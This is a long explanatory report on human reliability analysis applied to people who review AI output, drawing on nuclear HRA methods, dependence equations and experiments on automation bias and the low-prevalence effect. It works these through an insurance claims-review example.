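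The NRC's staff developed IDHEAS-ECA partly because analysts had begun to apply HRA to situations that older methods did not cover, such as external events and shut-down plants. Those methods did not cover AI-assisted work either, but an analyst can at least classify it using IDHEAS-ECA's functions.

### Attempts to include an AI adviser

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, treats automation bias as a problem of human and organisational reliability rather than a failure of the AI model. He examines the use of AI to summarise and check safety documents for nuclear regulators. His central question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors, which depends on the reviewer's miss rate. He finds that existing nuclear guidance covers how a regulator should evaluate automation at the plants it oversees, but not how it should manage AI in its own reviews. He describes his contribution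 as anticipatory, because few regulators use AI this way on a large scale and direct evidence is scarce.

Stein also narrows the old terms omission and commission. An omission is a failure to act because the automated system raised no alert, and a commission is following the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Neither term covers a reviewer who rejects correct advice. *Human Reliability Analysis*, a research wiki page with the same title as Adhikari and colleagues' review, includes that case among three new failures for analysts to model: following incorrect AI advice, overriding correct advice, and accepting fabricated information as fact.

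*Report 5*, a summary on the same wiki, considers how to fit these failures into existing methods. An analyst could add multipliers to SPAR-H for the AI's reliability and for how well the operator's trust matches it. SPAR-H has more trouble with dependence, because the operator's response depends on both the AI's recommendation and the operator's earlier actions, and its method can't represent the three together. IDHEAS-ECA adapts more easily, because an analyst can treat automation bias as a failure of decision-making and fatigue from too many alerts as a failure of detection. A wiki is a weak source, and the report describes all its error probabilities for AI-assisted work as illustrative. The main gap is that nobody has measured how often nuclear operators err when a language model advises them.

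Jafarli and Al-Douri present their study of the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 as a step towards analysing people and AI together. They applied Phoenix, a recent method that links working conditions to crew failures through a network of probabilities. They calculated HEPs for the pilots at each step of the emergency checklist, but left the AI's failure modes and error probabilities to future work. The software in the crash was a control function that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle, not AI in the current sense.

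Other researchers use AI to carry out the analysis itself. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (2025) examines generative AI as an aid to HRA. Machine learning can already sort accident reports that involve human error, but the paper identifies a gap in direct applications to traditional HRA methods. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to simulate control-room teams and study failures that arise between people, such as a junior operator keeping quiet in front of a senior one. A simulation like this may suggest failures that an analyst would otherwise overlook, but its error rates are those of language models. An analyst would have to compare them with the error rates of real crews before using them as HEPs.

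### Objections and replies

The oldest complaint about human reliability analysis is that it has too little data. For THERP, Swain and Guttmann drew on power plants, simulators, other industries, military records, experiments with artificial tasks and expert opinion. Extreme stress is especially hard to study, partly for ethical reasons. For a diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP's human error probability is 0.25, five times SPAR-H's 0.05.

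The developers used judgement where they lacked data. In 1995 they had no error rates for crews that worked badly together, so they likened such crews to ones with poor training or no procedures and chose a multiplier of 10. Later versions use multipliers of 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. Boring and Blackman report that values for better-than-normal conditions also came from expert judgement. They acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply as the method assumes.

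These uncertainties compound. In the worked example, halving all three multipliers reduces the HEP from 0.67 to 0.20, and the reviewer would miss about 12 of the day's 60 wrong claims. Doubling them raises the HEP to 0.94, and the reviewer would miss about 57.

Two analysts can also reach different results from the same facts. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice, for example by penalising a task for its complexity and again for the time the complexity takes up. One analyst might treat short time, complex claims and a poor screen as three separate problems and arrive at 0.67. Another might decide that the complexity and the screen matter only because they slow the reviewer down, apply the time multiplier alone, and arrive at 0.09. Both could defend their choice from the guidance. Boring and Blackman reply that rating a few factors leaves less room for disagreement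 than the older practice of matching a new task to an entry in a long table. That may be so, but it only compares the approach with a worse one. NRC researchers have compared HRA methods against the agency's list of good practices, and Adhikari and colleagues still call for much more comparative research.

Adhikari and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They argue that errors are socially defined, since people disagree about which actions are reasonable, and a sound decision can look like an error once it has turned out badly. They would prefer to study how people, teams and organisations behave without judging the behaviour first. In their project's survey of 61 failures in drinking-water systems, the researchers attributed 38% of 172 error conditions to human error and 36% to latent design errors. An investigator who stopped at the last person to touch the system might well have classed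 some of those design errors as human error.

On Flight 302, one of the aircraft's two angle sensors failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the other never went above 15.3. The control function used only the faulty one. According to Jafarli and Al-Douri, the warning that the sensors disagreed was an optional extra that the airline had not bought, and the pilots' training had not covered the function. The crew cut the power to it, as the checklist requires, but they had left the automatic throttle on, and at the resulting speed they could not turn the manual trim wheel. When they switched the power back on, the function pushed the nose down again and the aircraft could not recover.

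In Jafarli and Al-Douri's analysis, manual trimming has the highest error probability of any step, because of errors in the action phase. Their model includes training and the cockpit interface as causes, but the event in the tree is still a crew failure. A reader who looks only at the human error probabilities could therefore conclude that the remedy is better pilots.

Counting failures also misses some of what people contribute. HRA does credit recovery from errors, and Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge that later methods handle it better than early ones. But an analyst can credit recovery only from errors already in the tree. A claims reviewer who notices that a garage has started to pad its invoices may prevent losses that nobody thought to include.

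Practitioners have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Swain and Guttmann offered their probabilities for comparing designs and operating practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. The worked example is more helpful when used this way. Giving the reviewer a normal interface or a normal amount of time would reduce the HEP from 0.67 to 0.17, while simplifying the claims would reduce it only to 0.50. That ranking holds as long as the penalties for the interface and for time are larger than the penalty for complexity, whatever their exact size. Procedures, training and interfaces are matters of design, so an analyst who rates them is also looking beyond the individual. Adhikari and colleagues themselves think HRA probably achieves most when people use it to improve a system, and least when they use it to certify a failure probability that managers then trust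 too much.

Boring and Blackman advise analysts to compare SPAR-H results with a plant's history, other analyses and the views of people who know the work, and they do not claim that the method guarantees valid HEPs. Their advice suits a plant with decades of records but is harder to follow for a new AI pipeline. The practitioners' defence therefore justifies using the estimates to choose between designs, but not relying on an untested figure to decide whether a human check is good enough.

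### What carries over to reviewing AI output

The procedure applies to mixed human and AI pipelines almost unchanged, because listing tasks, defining an opportunity for error, crediting recovery and drawing a tree aren't specific to control rooms. The eight factors are also a useful checklist, but a designer has to add how often the AI is right and how persuasive its wrong answers are.

The base rate for action is the easiest of these numbers to reuse because it comes from simple physical tasks, such as operating a switch, and accidentally clicking "approve" instead of "send back" is a similar slip. One in a thousand is a sensible first guess for a clearly laid-out screen, and the insurer can test it by counting how often reviewers immediately reverse a decision.

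The base rate for diagnosis does not apply to the claims reviewer. In THERP's scenario, alarms alert the control-room staff to a problem, and they have half an hour to diagnose it. The reviewer has 29 seconds per claim and no alarm to identify the 60 claims out of 1,000 for which the summary recommends the wrong decision, so she has to notice a problem before she can diagnose it. An HEP of 0.01 would mean that she misses fewer than one of those 60 a day, and nothing in the nuclear data supports that expectation.

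For reviewing, the multipliers are only hypotheses about what makes the work harder. Too little time and a poor interface plausibly increase a reviewer's miss rate, but a factor of 10 taken from the difference between 20 and 30 minutes in a control room is weak evidence for the effect of having 14 seconds rather than 29 at a desk. The false rejection rate needs a separate estimate, because an HEP for missing a wrong claim cannot be used to predict how many of the 940 correct claims she will send back or spoil.

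An insurer that has no measurements can still put a range of miss rates into the tree and see whether its decision changes. If 12 wrong payments a day, the low end of the result, would be too many, it should redesign the check without waiting for a better estimate. If it could tolerate 57, the high end, the reviewer's exact miss rate hardly matters. If the most it could tolerate is between 12 and 57, it has to measure her miss rate.

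## Calculating how errors compound when checks are not independent

Suppose the insurer finds that its reviewer misses 10% of the errors she could catch. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 1% if the two were independent. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann call such independence between two people very unusual, so THERP raises the second person's HEP before multiplying it by the first person's.

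### Five levels of dependence

The analyst starts with *k*, the probability that the second task fails when no other task affects it. Dependence can have any strength, but THERP reduces it to five levels. Each level has an equation for the probability that the second task fails once the first has failed:

| Dependence | Equation | Result for *k* = 0.10 | Result for *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.01 |
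| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as one formula:

P(second fails | first has failed) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*,

where *d*, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read the formula is that in a share *d* of cases the second person simply repeats the failure, and in the rest he has his usual chance of failing. At high dependence, his own skill therefore matters little. Training that cut his *k* from 0.10 to 0.01 would reduce his miss rate on the first reviewer's misses only from 0.55 to 0.505.

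Swain and Guttmann prefer real data to the equations when data are available. Otherwise, the analyst judges the level of dependence and, if unsure between two levels, picks the higher one. Dependence increases when tasks are close in time, place or function, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. If one person checks another and the calculated chance of a joint failure is very low, the analyst should suspect that the chosen level is wrong.

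Their example is a tax return. Someone who checks a sum by adding the column again in the same direction has high dependence on the first attempt. Adding it upwards reduces the dependence to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. Starting afresh the next day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. If a tax firm prepares the return, the firm depends completely on the customer's figures, so a believable wrong expense goes through however good its accountants are. The claims reviewer depends on the clerk's record in the same way.

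### Miss rates for reviewers

The 1980 draft of the handbook also estimates how often a reviewer fails to notice an error:

| Kind of check | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check in which the reviewer takes measurements | 0.01 |
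| Second reviewer of a routine task | 0.5 (high dependence) |
| Third and later reviewers | No credit |

Swain and Guttmann had no data on reviewers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare, when the work was passive and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. The estimated 0.10 probability of missing an error has a range of 0.05 to 0.5, and it assumes that the reviewer can see the error without interpreting anything. A claims reviewer has to interpret every case, so 0.10 is an optimistic estimate for her.

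The figures also assume that people carry out the check as designed. In one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the required torque in his own instructions and then watch the meter while an assembler tightened a part. Instead, he asked the assembler what the torque should be, looked over the man's shoulder and said it was fine, while the assembler looked back at him and not at the meter. An analyst who credited this check with catching 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten. Even if only half the checks went this way and the rest caught 90% of errors, the miss rate would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.55.

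For repeated checks, the handbook cites an experiment by Harris and Chaney with experienced inspectors from an electronics plant. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15% more. Further inspections found much less, and after the sixth there was essentially nothing more to gain. If the inspections had been independent, each with a 45% chance of catching any given defect, the total found would have reached 70% after the second and 83% after the third, rather than about 60% and 75%. Of every 100 defects, the first inspection missed 55, and the second missed roughly 40 of those. With *k* at 0.55, that gives a *d* of about 0.4, between moderate and high dependence.

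The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expected less from routine work, where a second or third reviewer doesn't expect to find anything and may regard the job as make-work, so they assume high dependence and give no credit for more than two reviewers. They relied on judgement because nobody had studied repeated checks in nuclear plants.

### Whether a check makes other people careless

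Swain and Guttmann reject the common objection that a pipeline might do better without a check because people take less care when they know someone will review their work. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors lets only a tenth of them through, so the first person's error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the gain. Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in plant work. With a weaker reviewer who misses half the errors, the rate only has to double to cancel it. If the insurer's clerk relaxes because "someone checks it later", every extra mistake of a kind the reviewer can't see becomes a wrong payment.

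Later experiments partly support the handbook. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In the first experiment, neither inspector saw the other's marks. First inspectors knew that a second inspection would follow, but they searched for as long as people working alone and found at least as many targets. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50%, and second inspectors 46%. When Cymek combined the results of each pair, the pairs had found 71%, close to the roughly 73% expected under complete independence. People who work separately and can't see each other's results can therefore come close to independence.

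In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a supposed colleague, who was always right until the last quarter of the session and then missed every target. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. But they were not significantly faster than people working alone, and the two groups found about as many targets in the last quarter. The effect may be larger for busy people. Cymek cites an earlier study in which participants had to handle three tasks at once. Second reviewers who saw a reliable colleague's ratings checked substantially less, but the pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

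*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) provides the main evidence against the handbook. In the study, two people monitored the same automated system at the same time while doing other work. Participants who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and the pair's combined result was better than one person's.

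Reduced effort alone does not easily explain such a complete loss. Two people who each find 45% of failures instead of 60% would still find 70% between them if their misses were independent. Unless solo workers were already finding nearly nine failures in ten, the partners probably also missed many of the same ones. Unlike a clerk followed by a reviewer, the two people shared one job, and neither was clearly responsible for it. The second person added nothing in this experiment, which refutes any general assumption that two people must be better than one but does not show that a second person makes things worse.

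### The claims example solved

With a miss rate of 0.10, the claims reviewer lets through 5 of the model's 50 errors a day. She also lets through all 10 of the clerk's, because the summary hides them, so the insurer makes 15 wrong payments a day.

It is reasonable to assume high dependence for a second reviewer who reads the same summary and knows that a colleague has approved it. He misses 55% of the 5 model errors that reach him, or 2.75, and all 10 of the clerk's errors, for an average total of 12.75 a day. If the insurer instead shows the first reviewer the original documents and her miss rate stays the same, she misses 10% of all 60 errors, or 6 a day.

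| Arrangement | Model's errors paid | Clerk's errors paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, summary only | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Two reviewers, summary only, high dependence | 2.75 | 10 | 12.75 |
| Two reviewers, summary only, independent | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| One reviewer with the original documents | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Two reviewers with the documents, high dependence | 2.75 | 0.55 | 3.3 |

Adding the second reviewer prevents about two wrong payments a day, and access to the documents prevents nine. Even a perfect second reviewer who saw only the summary would let through 10 wrong payments a day. A second reviewer who wrongly rejected 2% of the correct claims would also add about 18 false rejections a day.

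This calculation assumes that her miss rate stays the same, which may be wrong because reading documents takes time and she has only 29 seconds for each claim. The documents still work better than a second reviewer as long as she misses fewer than about 21% of the 60 errors. If she misses more than 25%, the insurer would be worse off than when it started.

The 0.10 also assumes that the model's recommendation does not affect her judgement. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked 91 of 96 defects. Of the five it missed, students working alone found an average of 4.2 (a miss rate of 16%), and students checking after the robot found 3.3 (34%). These rates give a *d* of about 0.21 in THERP's formula.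 The same dependence would raise the claims reviewer's miss rate from 0.10 to 0.29. She would then pass about 15 of the model's errors instead of 5, and the insurer would make about 25 wrong payments a day.

### One cause behind several misses

Two reviewers can look strongly dependent even if they have never met. Suppose both see only the summary and, on any given claim, whether one misses an error doesn't affect whether the other does. The first misses 15 of the 60 errors, or 25%. If the second had a 25% chance of missing each error, the two together would miss 6.25%. But they miss 10.5 of the 60, or 17.5%, because neither can see the clerk's errors from the summary.

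In general, if the miss rate *m* varies from item to item and is the same for both reviewers, the share that both miss is

(average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

In the example, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is 0.0625 + 0.1125 = 0.175. The variance, 0.1125, is the increase over the rate for independent checks. Variation in difficulty may also explain some of the falling returns in Harris and Chaney's experiment, since the defects left after two inspections were probably the hardest to see. Separating the reviewers would reduce the dependence that comes from trusting a colleague, but not the dependence that comes from a shared blind spot.

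*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) calls this static causal dependence. The first failure is evidence of a source that both failures share, such as a confusing procedure, but it doesn't cause the second. Once the first reviewer misses an error, the chance that it came from the clerk rises from 10 in 60 to 10 in 15. The second reviewer's expected miss rate is then 10/15 × 1 + 5/15 × 0.10, or 0.70.

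Dependence is dynamic when the first failure changes the conditions for the next task, such as by leaving less time for it. Cheng and colleagues also use the term sequential dependence for cases where the second task arises only after a certain outcome of the first, as when a second reviewer receives only approved claims. That arrangement alone need not affect how well he works. They object that analysts usually apply preset levels of dependence as an adjustment after estimating each HEP, without modelling the mechanism. The insurer needs to know the mechanism because hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would not correct a misleading summary.

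A shared cause can also make a series of checks by one person fail together. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician uses one set of test equipment to check the calibration of three devices. If he sets the equipment up wrongly, which they expect once in 100 times, all three devices will seem to need adjusting. They assume that he always adjusts the first device, becomes suspicious at the second nine times in ten, and otherwise adjusts both the second and the third. The chance that he miscalibrates all three is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or one in 1,000. If the three errors were independent, each with the same 0.01 chance, all three would occur once in a million times.

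A more detailed version separates small faults from large ones and assumes that they are equally common. Large faults lead to adjustments that look too big, so the technician overlooks them throughout only once in 1,000 times, compared with once in ten for small faults. About 99% of undetected faults are therefore small. A claims model that misreads one policy clause could act like the badly set equipment and misjudge every claim under that clause. The reviewer would be more likely to notice payments that looked absurd than payments that were each slightly too high.

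### How far to trust the equations

According to Yang and Park, the handbook's values for *d* never had a documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them once there were data, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate *d* from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. If *w* students fail one action and *m* of them also fail the next, then

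*d* = (*m*/*w* − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. All eight exceed THERP's value for moderate dependence, about 14%. Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions were in different areas of the screen, which fits the handbook's advice about distance.

These estimates are based on very few students. The lowest comes from five students who failed one action, one of whom also failed the next. One more joint failure would have doubled it to 40%. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student. Every listed pair has at least one joint failure, so the list contains no pair that would have suggested zero dependence. Yang and Park took *k* from SPAR-H's base rate of 0.001 for actions, although between 6% and 33% of the students failed the first action in each pair. If the true *k* were 0.10, the lowest estimate would fall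 from 20% to 11%. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator, and they describe the analysis as preliminary. Their results give reason to doubt that one fixed value suits every "low" or "moderate" case, but they don't supply better values.

The equations also conflict with the laws of probability unless both tasks have the same error rate, as Herberger and Boring (2016) show in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. Suppose the first task fails with probability *q*, and the second fails with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*k* after the first fails. If the analyst treats successes in the same way, the second task fails with probability (1 − *d*)*k* after the first succeeds. Its overall failure rate is then (1 − *d*)*k* + *dq*, which equals *k* only when *q* = *k* or *d* = 0. Two reviewers who each miss 10% meet that condition. When the rates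 differ, the flaw matters most if the analyst takes *k* from the second task's overall failure rate in a log, because that rate already includes the effect of the first task.

Herberger and Boring also object that THERP leaves out negative dependence, where one failure makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who has just mishandled one pump may take more care with the next. Swain and Guttmann knew about negative dependence but omitted it because they considered it rare in a plant where people cooperate. A reviewer who has just caught a serious error may also slow down for a while, but an insurer would need data before relying on this effect.

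The NRC's newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* by Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), replaces the fixed levels with questions about what the first failure changes. The analyst looks for systems, locations, people, procedures or short time spans that the two tasks share, and works out how each could make the second task harder. In a quick version, the analyst gives each relevant factor an impact value and combines these values with the second task's own HEP, as if each were a separate way to fail. For a single factor, the arithmetic is the same as in THERP, except that the impact value replaces *d*. This method improves on the fixed levels because the analyst has to name a reason for every increase. For two claims reviewers, the reasons might be that they use the same guidelines and read the same summary.

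### How approved errors return

An error that passes the last check can do more damage than one wrong payment. An insurer may use approved claims to train or test its next model, or keep them as precedents for staff and software to look up. Bhasker describes a loop in which approved outputs carry undetected errors back into AI systems through people's labels and corrections, and says human approval makes the errors seem legitimate. She gives no measurements of this effect.

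On an ordinary day, the reviewer catches 45 of the model's 50 errors, which become useful training examples if staff correct them. The other 5 enter the archive as correct decisions. They are a tiny share of the day's approvals, but they are the kinds of error she tends to overlook. If she regularly passes padded invoices from one garage, a model trained on the archive learns to pay that garage.

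By contrast, a new model trained on the records learns nothing false about the policy from the clerk's 10 errors, because the existing model's decisions on those claims were correct given the recorded facts. But if the insurer later trains a model to read the claimants' documents directly, those 10 claims will have wrong labels, because the approved payments don't match the documents.

A simplified calculation shows how much the reviewer's miss rate matters. Suppose that each new version of the model makes *f* errors of its own and also repeats a share *r* of the errors that the reviewer approved in the previous version. With a miss rate of *m*, the number of errors settles at

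*f* / (1 − *rm*).

If *f* is 50 and the model repeats every approved error, the total settles at about 56 a day for a miss rate of 0.10 and about 111 for a miss rate of 0.55. If the reviewer catches nothing, the total grows by 50 with each version.

Using approved claims as the answer key for a test hides the problem, because the test counts past mistakes as correct answers. A model that refuses the padded invoices scores lower than one that repeats the old mistakes, so the insurer could see its accuracy score rise as the model gets worse.

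Precedents can spread an error faster than training does, because a wrong approval in the morning can influence a similar claim the same afternoon. If the model cites the earlier payment in its summary and the reviewer looks it up, she finds a genuine record with a colleague's approval. A second reviewer who searches the same archive will find the same record.

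## How reviewers respond when the AI is wrong

Most of the calculations so far assumed a miss rate. Researchers measure miss rates by showing people incorrect AI output and counting how often they accept it. People usually judge less accurately with wrong advice than with none, so a reviewer's accuracy without AI is a poor guide to how many of the model's errors she will catch.

### Errors of omission and commission

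Automation bias leads to errors of omission when the system raises no flag, and to errors of commission when it gives wrong advice. Suppose the claims summary doesn't mention that the policy excludes flood damage. The reviewer makes an error of omission if she approves the claim without looking for exclusions. If the summary recommends payment but gives a date of damage after the policy expired, and she approves the claim, she makes an error of commission because she gave too little weight to evidence on her screen.

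The circuit-board experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch measured omissions. Students who checked after the robot missed more of the defects it had left unmarked than students working alone did.

As evidence of errors of commission, Stein cites a study in which junior doctors read electrocardiograms with a system whose output the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Several other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a decision aid, and found that clinicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. That range leaves out the wrong answers that the aids corrected.

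People also predict their own behaviour badly. In one research programme, pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then did in a flight simulator. An insurer that asks its reviewers whether they would overrule the model will therefore learn little about whether they actually do.

The two errors can occur together. Stein describes a narrowing of hypotheses, where people search less widely for other explanations once a system has suggested one. If the summary attributes roof damage to a storm, the reviewer may check the storm clause carefully but never consider that the roof was old. She has then accepted a wrong description and, as a result, overlooked the clause that excludes wear and tear.

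### Why people miss rare errors

A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to find, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers watching for hazards.

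Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, helps to explain what changes. Each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so she needs a cutoff above which she rejects an item. If the impressions in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her *sensitivity*, *d*′. The position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the averages, is her *criterion*, *c*. Her error rates are then

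miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d*′/2) and false rejection rate = Φ(−*c* − *d*′/2),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value.

With a sensitivity of 2.56 and the cutoff at the midpoint, a reviewer misses 10% of wrong items and rejects 10% of correct ones. If she moves the cutoff up by 0.76, she misses 30% and rejects 2%. She can still tell wrong items from correct ones as well as before, but needs stronger evidence before she objects.

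*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people shifted their criterion substantially towards answering "nothing there", while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift was larger when prevalence dropped further, and it did not differ significantly between novices and professionals.

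Moving the cutoff is partly a sensible response. If *p* is the share of wrong items, and a miss costs as much as a false rejection, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

*c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*′.

The claims model misjudges 50 of the 990 claims that the clerk recorded correctly. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.56 who used this criterion would miss 45% of the model's errors and let 22 through. If a better model made only 5 errors, she would miss 78% of them and let about 4 through. Her miss rate would be higher, but the insurer would make fewer wrong payments. Missing a bad claim probably costs the insurer more than rechecking a good one, so it would want a lower cutoff. The reviewer can't be expected to guess how much lower it should be.

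The greater danger is that the better model later fails. If it goes back to making 50 errors a day and the reviewer keeps the criterion she adopted when it made 5, she would let 39 through, compared with 22 before the upgrade.

The effect may be smaller in a claims office. The pooled experiments tested visual search, in which people look for a known shape, whereas a claims reviewer judges a written argument. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few claims reviewers get such prompt feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of a target as targets become rarer. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported more extreme shifts, which may indicate publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

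The cause is not settled either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches with targets in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, asking a reviewer to be more suspicious would not help much, because her attention is elsewhere when she misses items. By contrast, the effects of a remedy reported in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* fit the criterion account. Of seven changes that one research group tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms, as that account predicts.

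### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an initially reliable AI gets worse. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from the AI.

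The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. Half the sounds in every block were abnormal, and the researchers had used a pilot study to match the blocks for difficulty. The screen also showed pictures of each sound. In the last block, the pictures came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that the system had failed.

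Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half heard the sound and recorded an answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about a case before they see advice. The researchers expected it to help participants notice and overrule wrong recommendations.

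Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI alone, so their changes introduced more errors than they fixed. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate than the participants who judged first had been before seeing its advice.

The last block shows most clearly how often people followed wrong advice, because every recommendation in it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 58% means that participants followed the advice 42% of the time. At that rate, the claims reviewer would let through 21 of the model's 50 errors a day, not the 5 expected from a 10% miss rate.

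The unaided accuracy of participants who judged first did not decline significantly across the blocks, even with the mismatched pictures, so harder sounds don't explain the fall. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer, so every change to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who did so had an accuracy of 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Each group had only 24 members, and individual scores varied widely. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points for the 13-point gap, so the last block alone is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it has no large benefit.

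Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine, but they describe this interpretation as exploratory.

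Some of that self-doubt was reasonable. Suppose a physician judges 80% of sounds correctly without the AI, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When she and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The table shows how often they would disagree and how often the AI would be right when they did.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per ten sounds | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
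|---|---|---|
| 96% (advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% (block 1) | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% (block 2) | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% (block 3) | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% (block 4) | 8.0 | 0% |

A physician who believed the advertised figure would be right to defer to the AI in most disagreements. By the second block, deferring had become a mistake, but she could not have learned this from any single disagreement. The clue was how often she and the AI disagreed, which a person concentrating on one sound at a time can easily miss. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can follow results across many cases, should share the job of detecting malfunctions.

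The experiment was artificial in several ways. Real systems rarely become wrong about everything, as the AI in the experiment did, so the drop in accuracy is probably larger than a typical malfunction would cause. A subtler fault would also give people fewer clues, so fewer might notice it. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, without a patient to examine or the fatigue and time pressure of a ward. The blocks always came in the same order, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. The large share of students is a lesser concern because experience had no detectable effect on the results, although a sample with 11 experienced physicians could reveal only a large difference.

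Other research supports judging first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. The results conflict, possibly because whether the first answer counts matters more than when the person gives it. Cymek's mammogram inspectors came close to independence because neither saw the other's marks and the findings of both counted. In the heart-sound study, participants could overwrite a correct first answer, and the final score did not reflect it.

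### Biased advice, explanations and training

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes an earlier and larger clinical trial that measured the effect of wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. Each clinician judged some cases alone, some with a reasonably accurate AI model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

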